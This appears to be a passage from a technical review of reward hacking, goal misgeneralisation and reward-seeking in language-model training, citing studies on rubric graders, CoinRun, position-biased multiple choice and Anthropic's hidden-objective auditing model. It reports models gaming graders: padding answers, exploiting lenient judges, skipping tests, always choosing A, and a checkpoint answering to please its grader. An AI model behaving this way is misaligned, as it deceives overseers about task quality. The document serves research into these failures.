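The lenient grader's three mistakes are typical. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36 per cent of cases the grader had accepted part of a requirement as the whole. In 35 per cent it had inferred something the answer left out, and in 29 per cent it had accepted a related topic or concept in place of the specific claim.

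Real rubrics can also call for things no reader wants. One medical question in the data used in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Its rubric calls for a brief answer, but also a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

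### The medical and science runs

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models, which are open language models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each training run used one set of questions and a different set for testing:

- The medical policies trained on questions with about 30 criteria each. The test was HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 prompts and rubrics written by physicians.
- The science policies trained on 29,418 questions with about 27 criteria each. The test was 368 questions from ResearchQA, a set of research questions, none of which appeared in training.

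GPT-4o mini graded the answers during training. Every 20 steps, it also graded the policy's answers to the test questions, which gave the proxy score. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, graded the same answers to give the gold score. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, which makes it too expensive to grade every training answer.

In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. In science, the gold score peaked at 67.5 per cent near step 200 and had fallen by about 22 points by step 600. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

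A grader that is always equally strict would shift the whole curve by the same amount, so constant strictness can't explain this fall. Claude's grading errors might have changed as the answers changed, but the answers had visibly deteriorated. Late in training they were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

### Training questions and unfamiliar ones

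The next table gives average scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies between steps 400 and 600. The middle row is the gold score plus the reported gap between the two graders.

| Questions and grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions, GPT-4o mini | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| Test questions, GPT-4o mini | 68.5% | 87.6% |
| Test questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

Most of the difference between the top and bottom rows comes from a lenient grader, which makes the policies in the top row look as if they had almost mastered their tasks. In medicine, the rows differ by about 70 points. Changing the grader accounts for 40.3 of these, and changing the questions and their rubrics accounts for 29.5. In science, the figures are 37.2 and 7.2. Even the 29.5 points are not all a failure to generalise, since the medical test is meant to be hard.

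Yang and colleagues do not report gold scores on the training questions, so their results don't show whether quality also fell there. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their policies on held-out questions from the same collections as the training questions. When GPT-4o mini gave the reward, the scores it assigned rose sharply, but scores from a panel of three stronger models improved much less and levelled off, so the reward was wrong even on familiar kinds of question.

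### Hiding part of the rubric

A policy that finds a cheap way to satisfy a criterion gets the same credit for it at every step. Many criteria are also generic, such as asking for a well-organised answer, so one template can earn credit on thousands of questions. Rubric Dropout makes this credit less dependable:

1. At each training step, the program randomly picks a fraction $f$ of the question's criteria to ignore, always keeping at least three.
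2. The policy writes 16 answers to the question, and the grader checks them against the full rubric.
3. The program calculates each answer's reward from the kept criteria only. All 16 answers share the same kept criteria, so their rewards remain comparable.
4. When the question comes up again at a later step, the program makes a new selection.

Testing always uses the full rubric. The method needs no extra calls to the grader.

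Dropout doesn't make a shortcut less rewarding on average. Let $\delta_k$ be an answer's lead over the group average on criterion $k$. If the program drops each criterion independently, the answer's total lead, before GRPO scales it, has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by a full point on a single criterion of weight 4, and another leads by a full point on four criteria of weight 1. With half the criteria hidden, both lead by 2 on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The extra noise should slow the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion. A template that satisfies many criteria at once would be affected less. Yang and colleagues offer this argument as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

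The table shows average gold scores between steps 400 and 600.

| Model size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The clearest gains are in science, especially for the largest model. Even there, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden. Dropout hardly changed the peaks, so its main benefit is a slower decline. It also changed the training reward by no more than 1.5 points at any model size, so the training reward was almost no help in telling which policies were better.

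The medical gains are much less certain. Hiding half the criteria did not help the smallest model. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it raised the score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same settings scored only 23.1. The other settings in the table had one run each, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

The researchers tried more dropout rates on the largest medical model. The gold score was 28.2 without dropout, 28.7 at a rate of 20 per cent, 29.2 at 30, 28.5 at 40, 30.1 at 50 and 27.7 at 60. They suggest that at 60 per cent, too few criteria remain to cover everything that makes an answer good. As an alternative to dropout, they gave more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most. This scored 27.0, lower than using neither method.

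Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, so hiding one copy leaves the others in place. If three criteria repeat a requirement and the program hides each with probability one half, it hides all three together only 12.5 per cent of the time. A variant called Block Dropout raises that figure to 50 per cent by grouping criteria with similar wording and hiding each group together. It beat ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the largest gain, on the 4-billion-parameter medical model, came from a comparison with the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs, and the stronger run scored higher than both Block Dropout runs.

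### Graders that are too generous

GPT-4o mini's errors look tolerable before the policy is trained. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its verdicts with their panel's on answers from an untrained policy. GPT-4o mini wrongly credited 10.3 per cent of medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8 per cent. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8 per cent and wrongly rejected 4.4 per cent.

As training continued, a growing share of the policy's new credit came from the grader's generous errors. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39 per cent of these new credits early in training and 65 per cent by the end. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share they all rejected stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, likewise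 concludes that a grader's error rate matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce its errors.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted errors in a grader to see when a policy would exploit them. They added a bonus to the grader's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature had correlated with good answers early in training. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with a clean grader and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

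### Rubrics that leave out what matters

A better grader can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the medical policy trained with the stronger grader against the original model. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but the same judges without the rubrics preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. Over 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little penalised errors or padding. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

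*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of this problem to adding up points across criteria. In the botulism example, an answer that omits the emergency advice loses 4 points, but in a rubric with 30 criteria it could regain them by including general information. In the paper's test of a 4-billion-parameter medical policy, ordinary rubric training raised the HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on separate criteria agreed by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a parent wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

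Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer earned credit only if it met every criterion in a group, raised the second score to 34.9. Shortening the answers by 42 per cent raised it only to 27.1, so length alone did not cause the drop. Neither change returned the score to its starting value.

### Whether written criteria are harder to exploit

Several comparisons favour rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues found that a policy trained with rubrics scored up to 31 per cent higher in relative terms on HealthBench than one trained on a grader's overall score from 1 to 10. But GPT-4o mini graded both the training and this test, so some of the gain may have come from exploiting its errors. Such exploitation is less likely to explain a 7 per cent relative gain on multiple-choice science questions. The best version gave the grader the whole rubric and asked for one overall score instead of adding up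 separate verdicts.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists directly with learned reward models. Training on checklists improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all five benchmarks. Training on scores from a leading Skywork reward model helped on some and hurt on others, although it did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval. The models learned from fixed pairs of answers through direct preference optimisation, which gives a policy fewer chances to find exploits than a long run of reinforcement learning. Early versions still learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers had to add a criterion against this to every checklist.

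Better criteria can also delay the decline. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model pairs of very good answers and asked it to add criteria that would tell them apart. Policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse quickly, while those trained on the refined rubrics held their gains for much longer before overoptimisation appeared. The refined rubrics matched the reference judge's preference on only about 48 per cent of pairs of strong answers, counting ties as errors, compared with 40 per cent for the original rubrics.

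Written criteria therefore don't reliably prevent exploitation, and the medical and science runs show that it can be severe. The clearer advantage of written criteria is that engineers can see what earns credit and change it. Before any training, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and regraded them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping the criteria stopped such naming from raising the reward, but deleting the advice still lowered it by only 0.8 points.

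## When training reward leaves behaviour on new inputs undetermined

Even if a rubric scored every training answer correctly, the policy could still fail on new questions, because several behaviours may earn the maximum reward in training and differ only on inputs not seen in training.

### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game with computer-generated levels. The player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and finishes the level by reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train an agent to play CoinRun. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin stood at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that simply ran to the right would earn the same reward as one that sought the coin.

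In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills on unfamiliar inputs but acts as if it had a goal other than the one training rewarded. An agent that got stuck or died would have failed in a more ordinary way, by losing its skills.

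Counting coins can hide the problem, because an agent that runs right collects some by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to run right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to check. The agent went straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. But the critic, the part of a PPO agent that predicts future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The policy and the critic had therefore generalised differently from the same rewards.

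In another experiment, there was no obviously right way to generalise. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Training had never separated colour from shape, so the reward did not determine which one mattered.

Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The maze was harder to fix, because an agent trained with cheese near the top right corner kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

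Average reward is a weak signal of such a failure. Suppose 2 per cent of levels place the coin at random, and an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in 55 per cent of those levels. The agent then loses only $0.02\times0.45$, or 0.9 per cent, of the possible reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore proposes training the agent to minimise its largest expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable reward. On the levels with randomly placed coins, the expected regret is 45 per cent of the possible reward, however rare those levels are. With idealised training, this objective is guaranteed to be robust to goal misgeneralisation. Agents trained with existing methods based on it still misgeneralise sometimes, though less often than with ordinary training.

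### When the right answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They used GRPO to train models on 1,266 school mathematics problems, rewritten as multiple-choice questions with the correct answer always at option A. Every label was correct, but a model could earn full reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

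On 135 test questions with shuffled options, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94 per cent of the time and got 31 per cent right. Without the biased training it got 82 per cent right, and guessing would give 25 per cent. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not adopt the shortcut of choosing A, although size alone did not predict which models would avoid it.

Some models could still do the mathematics. In about 66 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's test answers, the written reasoning supported the correct solution but the final choice was wrong, according to a language model used as a judge. A stricter check, which looked only at the last number in the reasoning, gave 19 per cent. The training may have encouraged this mismatch between reasoning and answers, because its first stage asked for a letter with no reasoning, and choosing A is then much easier than solving the problem.

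The habit of choosing A also spread from mathematics to other subjects. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 72 to 80 per cent of 50 questions on biology, logic and other topics, compared with 24 to 32 per cent after unbiased training. Another 200 steps of training with shuffled options removed the habit from some models, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84 per cent of the questions outside mathematics, which an engineer who tested the repair only on mathematics could miss.

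### Choosing between policies the model already has

In these experiments the researchers had to infer from the tests which alternative the model had learned. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, planted the alternatives themselves. They took multiple-choice questions from a standard test and put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front, using the same questions with both labels. Then they defined two policies:

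- Alice begins each reply with "I am Alice", answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B.
- Bob begins with "I am Bob", refuses under label A and answers correctly under label B.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on 1,500 example replies, half from each policy. The model learned to reply as Alice or Bob about equally often, whatever the label. They then ran reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all labelled A, and rewarded correct answers regardless of which name the model used. The table shows averages over five runs.

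| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After training on A |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies as Alice | about 0.5 | about 1 |
| Accuracy on set A | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy on set B | 0.40 | 0 |

The model still had the ability to answer the questions in set B, because they were the same questions as in set A, and the original Gemma got 65 per cent of them right. Training on set B instead produced the reverse pattern. The model could have done better overall by replying as Alice under label A and as Bob under label B. But on set A that policy earns the same reward as replying as Alice under both labels, so training on set A did not favour it.

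Accuracy on A did not double along with Alice's share. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to measuring accuracy using only the model's most probable output, which exaggerates small imbalances in the starting mixture. When they sampled replies in the usual way in a preliminary test, accuracy roughly doubled, from 0.30 to 0.60.

Their Proposition 2.1 explains the selection in an idealised model where the component policies stay fixed and training changes only each one's share of the replies. Policy $i$ has a share $w_i$ proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, where training can raise or lower $\eta_i$, and the shares add up to one.

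If $r_i$ is policy $i$'s average reward on the training inputs and $\bar R$ is the average for the whole mixture, following the gradient of the reward gives

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar R)$$

On set A, Bob always refuses and earns nothing, so Alice is above the average and Bob below it. The proposition's first part states that the share of every policy with less than the highest reward shrinks to zero. The proof uses $v_i=e^{-\eta_i}$, which is large when a policy's share is small. For a best policy $j$ and a worse one $k$,

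$$v_k(t)-v_j(t)=v_k(0)-v_j(0)+(r_j-r_k)\,I(t)$$

where $I(t)$ is a positive quantity that is the same for every pair. The hard part of the proof is showing that $I(t)$ grows without limit. Since $v_j$ never rises, $v_k$ must then go to infinity, and policy $k$ disappears.

The second part covers ties. If two policies both earn the highest reward, the difference between their $v$ values stays constant while both values fall, so the ratio of the initially more common policy's share to the other's grows.

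This is a problem for any policy that generalises well. We can add a third policy, Cora, which answers correctly under both labels and matches Alice's accuracy on set A. The starting shares are 40 per cent for Alice, 40 for Bob and 20 for Cora. By the time training on set A has cut Bob's share to 1 per cent, the equations put Alice's at 88 per cent and Cora's at 11. The share of replies that attempt the questions in set B has fallen from 60 per cent to 12, although Cora's reward was never lower than Alice's.

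The growing lead depends on the learning rule. Under the exponential tilt derived earlier, Alice and Cora would grow by the same factor because their rewards are equal, so their ratio would stay at two to one and Cora would end with about a third. Neither rule favours Cora, because the $r_i$ are averages over training inputs and don't depend on behaviour on set B.

Barzdukas and colleagues also labelled questions by year. They mixed three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 moved the model to the matching policy each time, but its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. That result was nearly guaranteed, since no policy in the mixture answered 2027 questions, but it illustrates how regular retraining on recent tasks could repeatedly correct failures on those tasks while the model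 still fails on later ones.

The main limitation is that the researchers deliberately put the policies into the model. Ordinary training doesn't involve two named characters and a label on every question. The result held for three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It also held when two different question sets replaced the labels, and mostly held when the policies differed in the language of their reasoning instead of their names. The researchers found it hard to combine these changes in one experiment. Their experiments show that rewarding correct answers on one set of tasks can destroy performance on another, but they did not estimate how often ordinary training does this.

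### What decides when the reward does not

Behaviour that the reward leaves undetermined can still be predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Most agents were trained on one object and then another. The researchers then put two objects in each test maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, similar to a chess rating. In about 90 per cent of the pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach first more often, even though the agents had never had to choose between objects during training.

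The agents' preferences depended on the network and the order of training. They usually preferred shape over colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem, so a rule drawn from one experiment may not hold in another. Agents were still drawn to features of the first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent relied more on that feature and learned less about the new one. Two agents with the same final training task can behave differently on new inputs because of what each learned before.

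Something similar seems to have happened with Anthropic's Claude 4 models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of their safety training was chat without tools. This had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat, but it carried over only partly to agent tasks, where a model acts by calling tools. The researchers considered whether training had rewarded the bad behaviour and concluded that it was largely due to a gap in what the training covered, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned from its pretraining text. When they later added tool descriptions to the chat prompts, behaviour on the agent tests improved somewhat faster, even though the tools were never needed.

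*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found a similar gap in five models, using 2,304 prompts. In the worst cases, models made an unsafe tool call on 66 per cent of the requests they had refused in chat. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of how safely it used tools.

More training on a few agent tasks may not make a model behave safely on new ones. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared models that imitated a safe teacher with models that imitated one that ignored safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new ones. The paper's explanation is that what counts as safe depends on the task in a complicated way. For instance, deleting files can be routine in one task but do serious damage in another.

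### Evidence that reinforcement learning generalises well

Direct comparisons mostly suggest that reinforcement learning generalises better than the alternatives, though the evidence above might suggest otherwise. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on 7-billion-parameter models, using GPT-4 to judge the outputs against reference answers. The paper tested summarisers trained on Reddit posts on news articles, and instruction-following models on two new sets of instructions, the harder of which combined several dependent steps in each request.

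RLHF scored higher on every test set, familiar or new. This could simply mean that it produces a better model everywhere, so the researchers also measured how much each model's score fell from familiar to new inputs. The falls were similar for news articles and the easier instructions, but RLHF's score fell much less on the multi-step instructions. Its advantage in generalisation was therefore clear only for the largest shift, which may be the most relevant one for a public chatbot.

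The drawback of RLHF was less diverse output. When the researchers sampled 16 summaries of one post from each model, the RLHF model's were much more alike in wording and meaning than the fine-tuned model's. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. A stronger KL penalty did not restore the variety and made the summaries worse.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, reported a starker contrast between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In one task, models had to use the values of four playing cards in an arithmetic expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL raised success under the new rule from 11.5 to 15.0 per cent, while SFT cut it to 3.4 per cent. In a navigation task, the models learned to give compass directions and then had to use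 "left" and "right". RL raised the share of correct steps from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while SFT cut it to 1.3 per cent, probably because the fine-tuned model kept giving compass directions.

Two tests from 2026 suggest that much of this contrast came from how researchers fine-tuned the models. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 20,480 worked mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, the model had improved little outside mathematics and had got worse at some tasks, as earlier work had found. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44 to 63 per cent on graduate-level science questions and from 38 to 55 per cent on coding. Weaker models gained much less from the same data. But the trained models were also less safe, complying with more harmful requests.

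Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared reinforcement learning and fine-tuning with different amounts of data. Usually, reinforcement learning trains on eight attempts at each question and fine-tuning on one correct solution. With one solution per question, fine-tuning on mathematics generalised worse to other reasoning tasks than reinforcement learning did. When both methods had about 138,000 attempts, including wrong ones, they generalised about equally well. With the best mixture of sources, fine-tuning generalised better.

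This result is weaker evidence for fine-tuning than it seems, because 90 per cent of the best mixture came from the model that reinforcement learning had already trained. It suggests that the advantage comes largely from the variety and source of the attempts, and that a second model can gain it by imitating them. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that fine-tuning may generalise poorly because of bad training conditions and not because of an inherent limit.

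These findings are consistent with the CoinRun result. Benchmarks in science, coding and card games mostly measure whether a skill carries over, and the CoinRun agent's skill at running and jumping carried over well. Its failure appeared only when the coin and the end of the level were in different places. A broad benchmark may contain few questions that separate a shortcut from the intended behaviour. The studies by Chu, Ren and Hou are also only indirect evidence about learned reward models, because their reinforcement learning, where there was any, used rewards from a program.

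### Telling a wrong reward from bad generalisation

When a policy fails on a new input, engineers can score the failing output with the original reward to see whether the reward was wrong or the policy misgeneralised. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy exploiting a wrong reward scores highly while misbehaving, whereas one that has misgeneralised scores poorly. The CoinRun agent got no reward for reaching the end of a level without the coin, and a model that wrongly chose option A would have scored nothing for correctness. But the spinning robot arm received a far higher return under the learned reward than the arm that did the task, so in that case the reward was wrong.

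A reward model's scores only rank replies to the same question, so engineers need a good reply to compare with the policy's. For example, the cooking assistant's answer about preserving green beans mentions botulism only at the end. Engineers can write a second version with the warning at the top. If the reward model scores the rewrite higher, its ranking is correct in this case and the policy has generalised badly. The engineers can then keep the reward model and add questions about preserving food to the training prompts. If the original scores higher, they first need new comparisons from labellers.

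The test works only if the reward model is reliable on the new inputs. Kirk and colleagues' reward model agreed with human choices 75.8 per cent of the time on Reddit summaries and 71.6 per cent on news summaries. Labellers also agreed less with each other on news, so the reward model had probably lost little real accuracy. Kirk and colleagues concluded that best-of-16 sampling did worse on news because of the model writing the summaries, not the reward model.

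Anthropic's reward model was less dependable on agent tasks. When Kutasov and colleagues used it to select examples of good behaviour for fine-tuning, the results were worse than when a language model selected them by following instructions for judging them. They think the reward model, like Claude at the time, was poorly calibrated about what good behaviour looked like in that setting. Anyone using its scores to work out why an agent was failing could easily have identified the wrong cause.

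A high score for a bad output also doesn't prove that the reward taught the policy to produce it. The cooking company's reward model might prefer late warnings only on questions about preserving food, which training never included. The policy can't have learned from scores it never received, so the two models would have failed separately on the same new inputs. To check for this, the company could ask people to judge a sample of replies from training. If their judgments match the reward model's, the training rewards were probably sound. But adding questions about preserving food to the training set without first correcting the reward model would teach the policy to put the warning last.

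## Models that learn to please the grader in general

Language models train on text about reward models, graders and reinforcement learning. A model can therefore learn to predict what its grader rewards and do that, which the CoinRun agent could not, rather than learn one habit that happens to score well.

### One habit or a general tendency

Suppose a company trains two cooking assistants against a reward model that overrates long recipes. One learns to pad its recipes. The other learns to do whatever it predicts its grader will reward, and it predicts that graders reward long recipes. The two assistants could produce identical outputs in training, but they should behave differently on new inputs.

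| New situation | Padding habit | General tendency to please graders |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar topic | Probably pads | Pads if it believes graders reward padding there |
| Evidence that the grader now rewards short answers | Still pads | Writes short answers |
| No sign of any grader | Still pads | Hard to predict |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, an evaluation's scoring program, or a monitor that watches the deployed model.

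Reward hacking is a behaviour, and a model can do it without seeking reward. A coding model that marks every difficult unit test as "skip" exploits an error in its reward, but it may do so out of habit, without representing a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeking model with an accurate grader may never hack, because doing the task properly gets the most reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly counts fixed patterns, such as hardcoding answers to faulty test cases, as reward hacking and treats them separately from reward-seeking.

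Reward-seeking can develop whether or not the reward is wrong. If every training score is deserved, a reward-seeking policy scores as well as one with the intended aim, so the reward can't distinguish them, as with the tied policies in the mixture experiment. If the grader sometimes makes mistakes, the reward-seeking policy scores slightly higher. Suppose the grader gives an undeserved point on 2 per cent of tasks, and only the reward-seeking policy gets it. In an idealised choice between the two policies with $\beta=0.01$, the exponential tilt multiplies the reward-seeking policy's odds by $e^{0.02/0.01}$, or about 7.4.

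### Fifty-two invented biases

Anthropic deliberately built a model with this tendency for auditors to practice on. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make. One was scoring recipes higher for containing chocolate, even recipes for omelettes.

The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents, written by a language model, that presented all 52 biases as fact. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and held out the other five. The model exploited biases it had been trained to exploit, such as adding chocolate to a sushi recipe, but also some it had seen only in the documents. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the documents describe them as favoured by reward models, so learning 47 separate habits would not explain why the model exploited held-out biases.

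Anthropic found more direct evidence inside the model. While the model wrote a chocolate omelette recipe, some of its active features (patterns of internal activity that tend to go with one concept) represented reward-model biases. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that the features were causing the model to add the chocolate.

In the audit, three of four teams identified both the cause and the list of biases, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

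Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each prompt they sampled several replies, scored each one by how many relevant biases it exploited, and paired the two highest-scoring replies with the two lowest. They then tested five trained biases and five held-out ones with 100 prompts each.

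DPO made the model exploit both groups of biases more often. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring replies alone also increased exploitation of the trained biases, but it reduced exploitation of the held-out ones to below the level measured after the document stage. The researchers suggest that this drop came from their filter, which was meant to remove every example where a held-out bias was relevant but may have missed some in which the reply didn't exploit the bias. Fine-tuning would have taught the model to copy those replies. DPO learns from the contrast within each pair, so a pair in which neither reply exploited a held-out bias wouldn't have taught the model to avoid exploiting it.

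A harder test used preferences that appeared in none of the training documents. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which mentioned a preference, such as one for bullet points. Some versions attributed the preference to a reward model and others to someone else, such as a mathematician or an academic reviewer. A model that generally tries to please graders should follow the preference more often when it belongs to a reward model. For Anthropic's Haiku model, the gap between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points over training. For Llama it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

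Llama's behaviour therefore lies between the two columns of the cooking table. It had learned to exploit biases it was never trained to exploit, as long as they came from the documents, but there is little sign that it would follow a grader's preference it had just read about. Even Haiku's 11-point shift is modest for a model that researchers deliberately trained this way.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

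Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for the same tendency in a model that nobody had designed to have it. They studied checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

A model's written reasoning gives some evidence of whether it has learned to please the grader. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a block of metadata seemed to show that the grader rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. But a model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Capable models may also treat a grader preference stated in the prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 took the conflict between grader and user for a test and sided with the user.

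The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. Their method, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, has four steps:

1. They pick a neutral feature of code with two mutually exclusive options. For instance, a Python programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an ordinary loop.
2. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions. It writes as many again in which another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants loops. The documents never describe how AI models respond, so the model has no behaviour to copy from them.
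3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the checkpoint on these documents and a second copy on a set with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

With $R$ as the share of solutions that have feature $f$, the grader gap is

$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,\,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},\,D_f)$$

where $G_f$ means that the documents say the grader prefers the feature, and $D_{\neg f}$ that the other authority prefers its opposite. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

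The second authority is there because a model might infer one party's preference from another's. If graders reward comprehensions, perhaps users like them too, and a model that only wants to serve users would then write more of them. A simple linear model shows how the contrast deals with this. Suppose the log-odds of using the feature are $b+gG+dD$, where $G$ and $D$ are +1 or −1 according to what each authority prefers, and $g$ and $d$ are the weights that the model gives them. Suppose also that a fraction $t$ of each preference spills over into the model's belief about the other authority. The difference in log-odds between the two copies is then

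$$\text{grader documents only: } 2(g+td)\qquad\qquad\text{opposed documents: } 2(1-t)(g-d)$$

The first expression can be positive even if the model gives the grader no weight, whereas the second is positive only if the grader has more weight than the other authority. Højmark and colleagues had this problem in early trials that used one authority at a time. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions.

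The opposed expression also shows that the gap is a relative measure, so a gap of zero could mean that the model follows both authorities equally or ignores both.

### What happened over the o3 run

The researchers tested four checkpoints, from early to late in the run. They used three features of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU regulation included as a control. They fine-tuned a separate copy for every combination of feature, pair of authorities and direction, which made 36 copies per checkpoint.

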